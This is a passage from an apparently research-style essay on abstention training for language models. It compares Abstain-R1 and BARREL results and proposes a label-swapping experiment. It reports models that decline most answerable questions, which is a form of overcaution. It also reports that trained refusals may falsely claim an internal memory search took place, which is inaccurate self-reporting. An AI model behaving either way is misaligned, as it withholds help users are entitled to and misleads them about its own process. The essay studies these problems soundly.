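Of the 52-point gain, 40 points came from the prompt and 12 from training. Abstain-R1 was also less accurate on the answerable questions than the original model with the standard prompt (44.9% vs. 49.1%).

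Thakur and colleagues conclude that training for abstention moves a model along the trade-off between answering and declining without improving it. This fits their results for two models trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Those models correctly declined nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions but attempted fewer than half of the answerable ones. For Abstain-R1, the conclusion seems slightly too strong. With the same prompt, training increased correct abstention by 12 points and reduced attempts by only 3 points, which suggests a small real improvement. Part of the improvement may come from the model admitting ignorance where it previously claimed that an item didn't exist. The test also differed from Abstain-R1's training, which included no retrieved passages.

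Abstention training can therefore teach a model to use information about which questions it is likely to get right. BARREL also did better than a cutoff on the model's stated confidence. When Yang and colleagues replaced low-confidence answers from the Llama-based model with "I don't know", it got 38.7% right and 49.7% wrong, compared with 40.7% right and 29.6% wrong for BARREL. But the information a model learns to use may be mostly about which questions are hard in general. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention training carried over poorly to new domains. The predictors trained by Yax and colleagues followed consistency more than accuracy on unfamiliar topics.

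The wording of a refusal is also weak evidence. For BARREL's training data, GPT-4 was told to pretend it didn't know the answers to unknown questions and to write the reasoning accordingly. A model trained on this text may write that it searched its memory and found no evidence, even if nothing like that happened internally.

Swapping the labels would test more directly whether refusals depend on a model's own knowledge. A developer could train one copy of a model on its own labels and another copy on a different model's labels for the same questions, then test both copies on new topics, using only questions that one model can answer and the other can't. If both copies were equally good at declining questions the original model can't answer, its own labels would have taught it nothing about its own knowledge beyond which questions are generally hard. If the copy trained on its own labels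 did clearly better, the refusals would depend at least partly on what that model knows.
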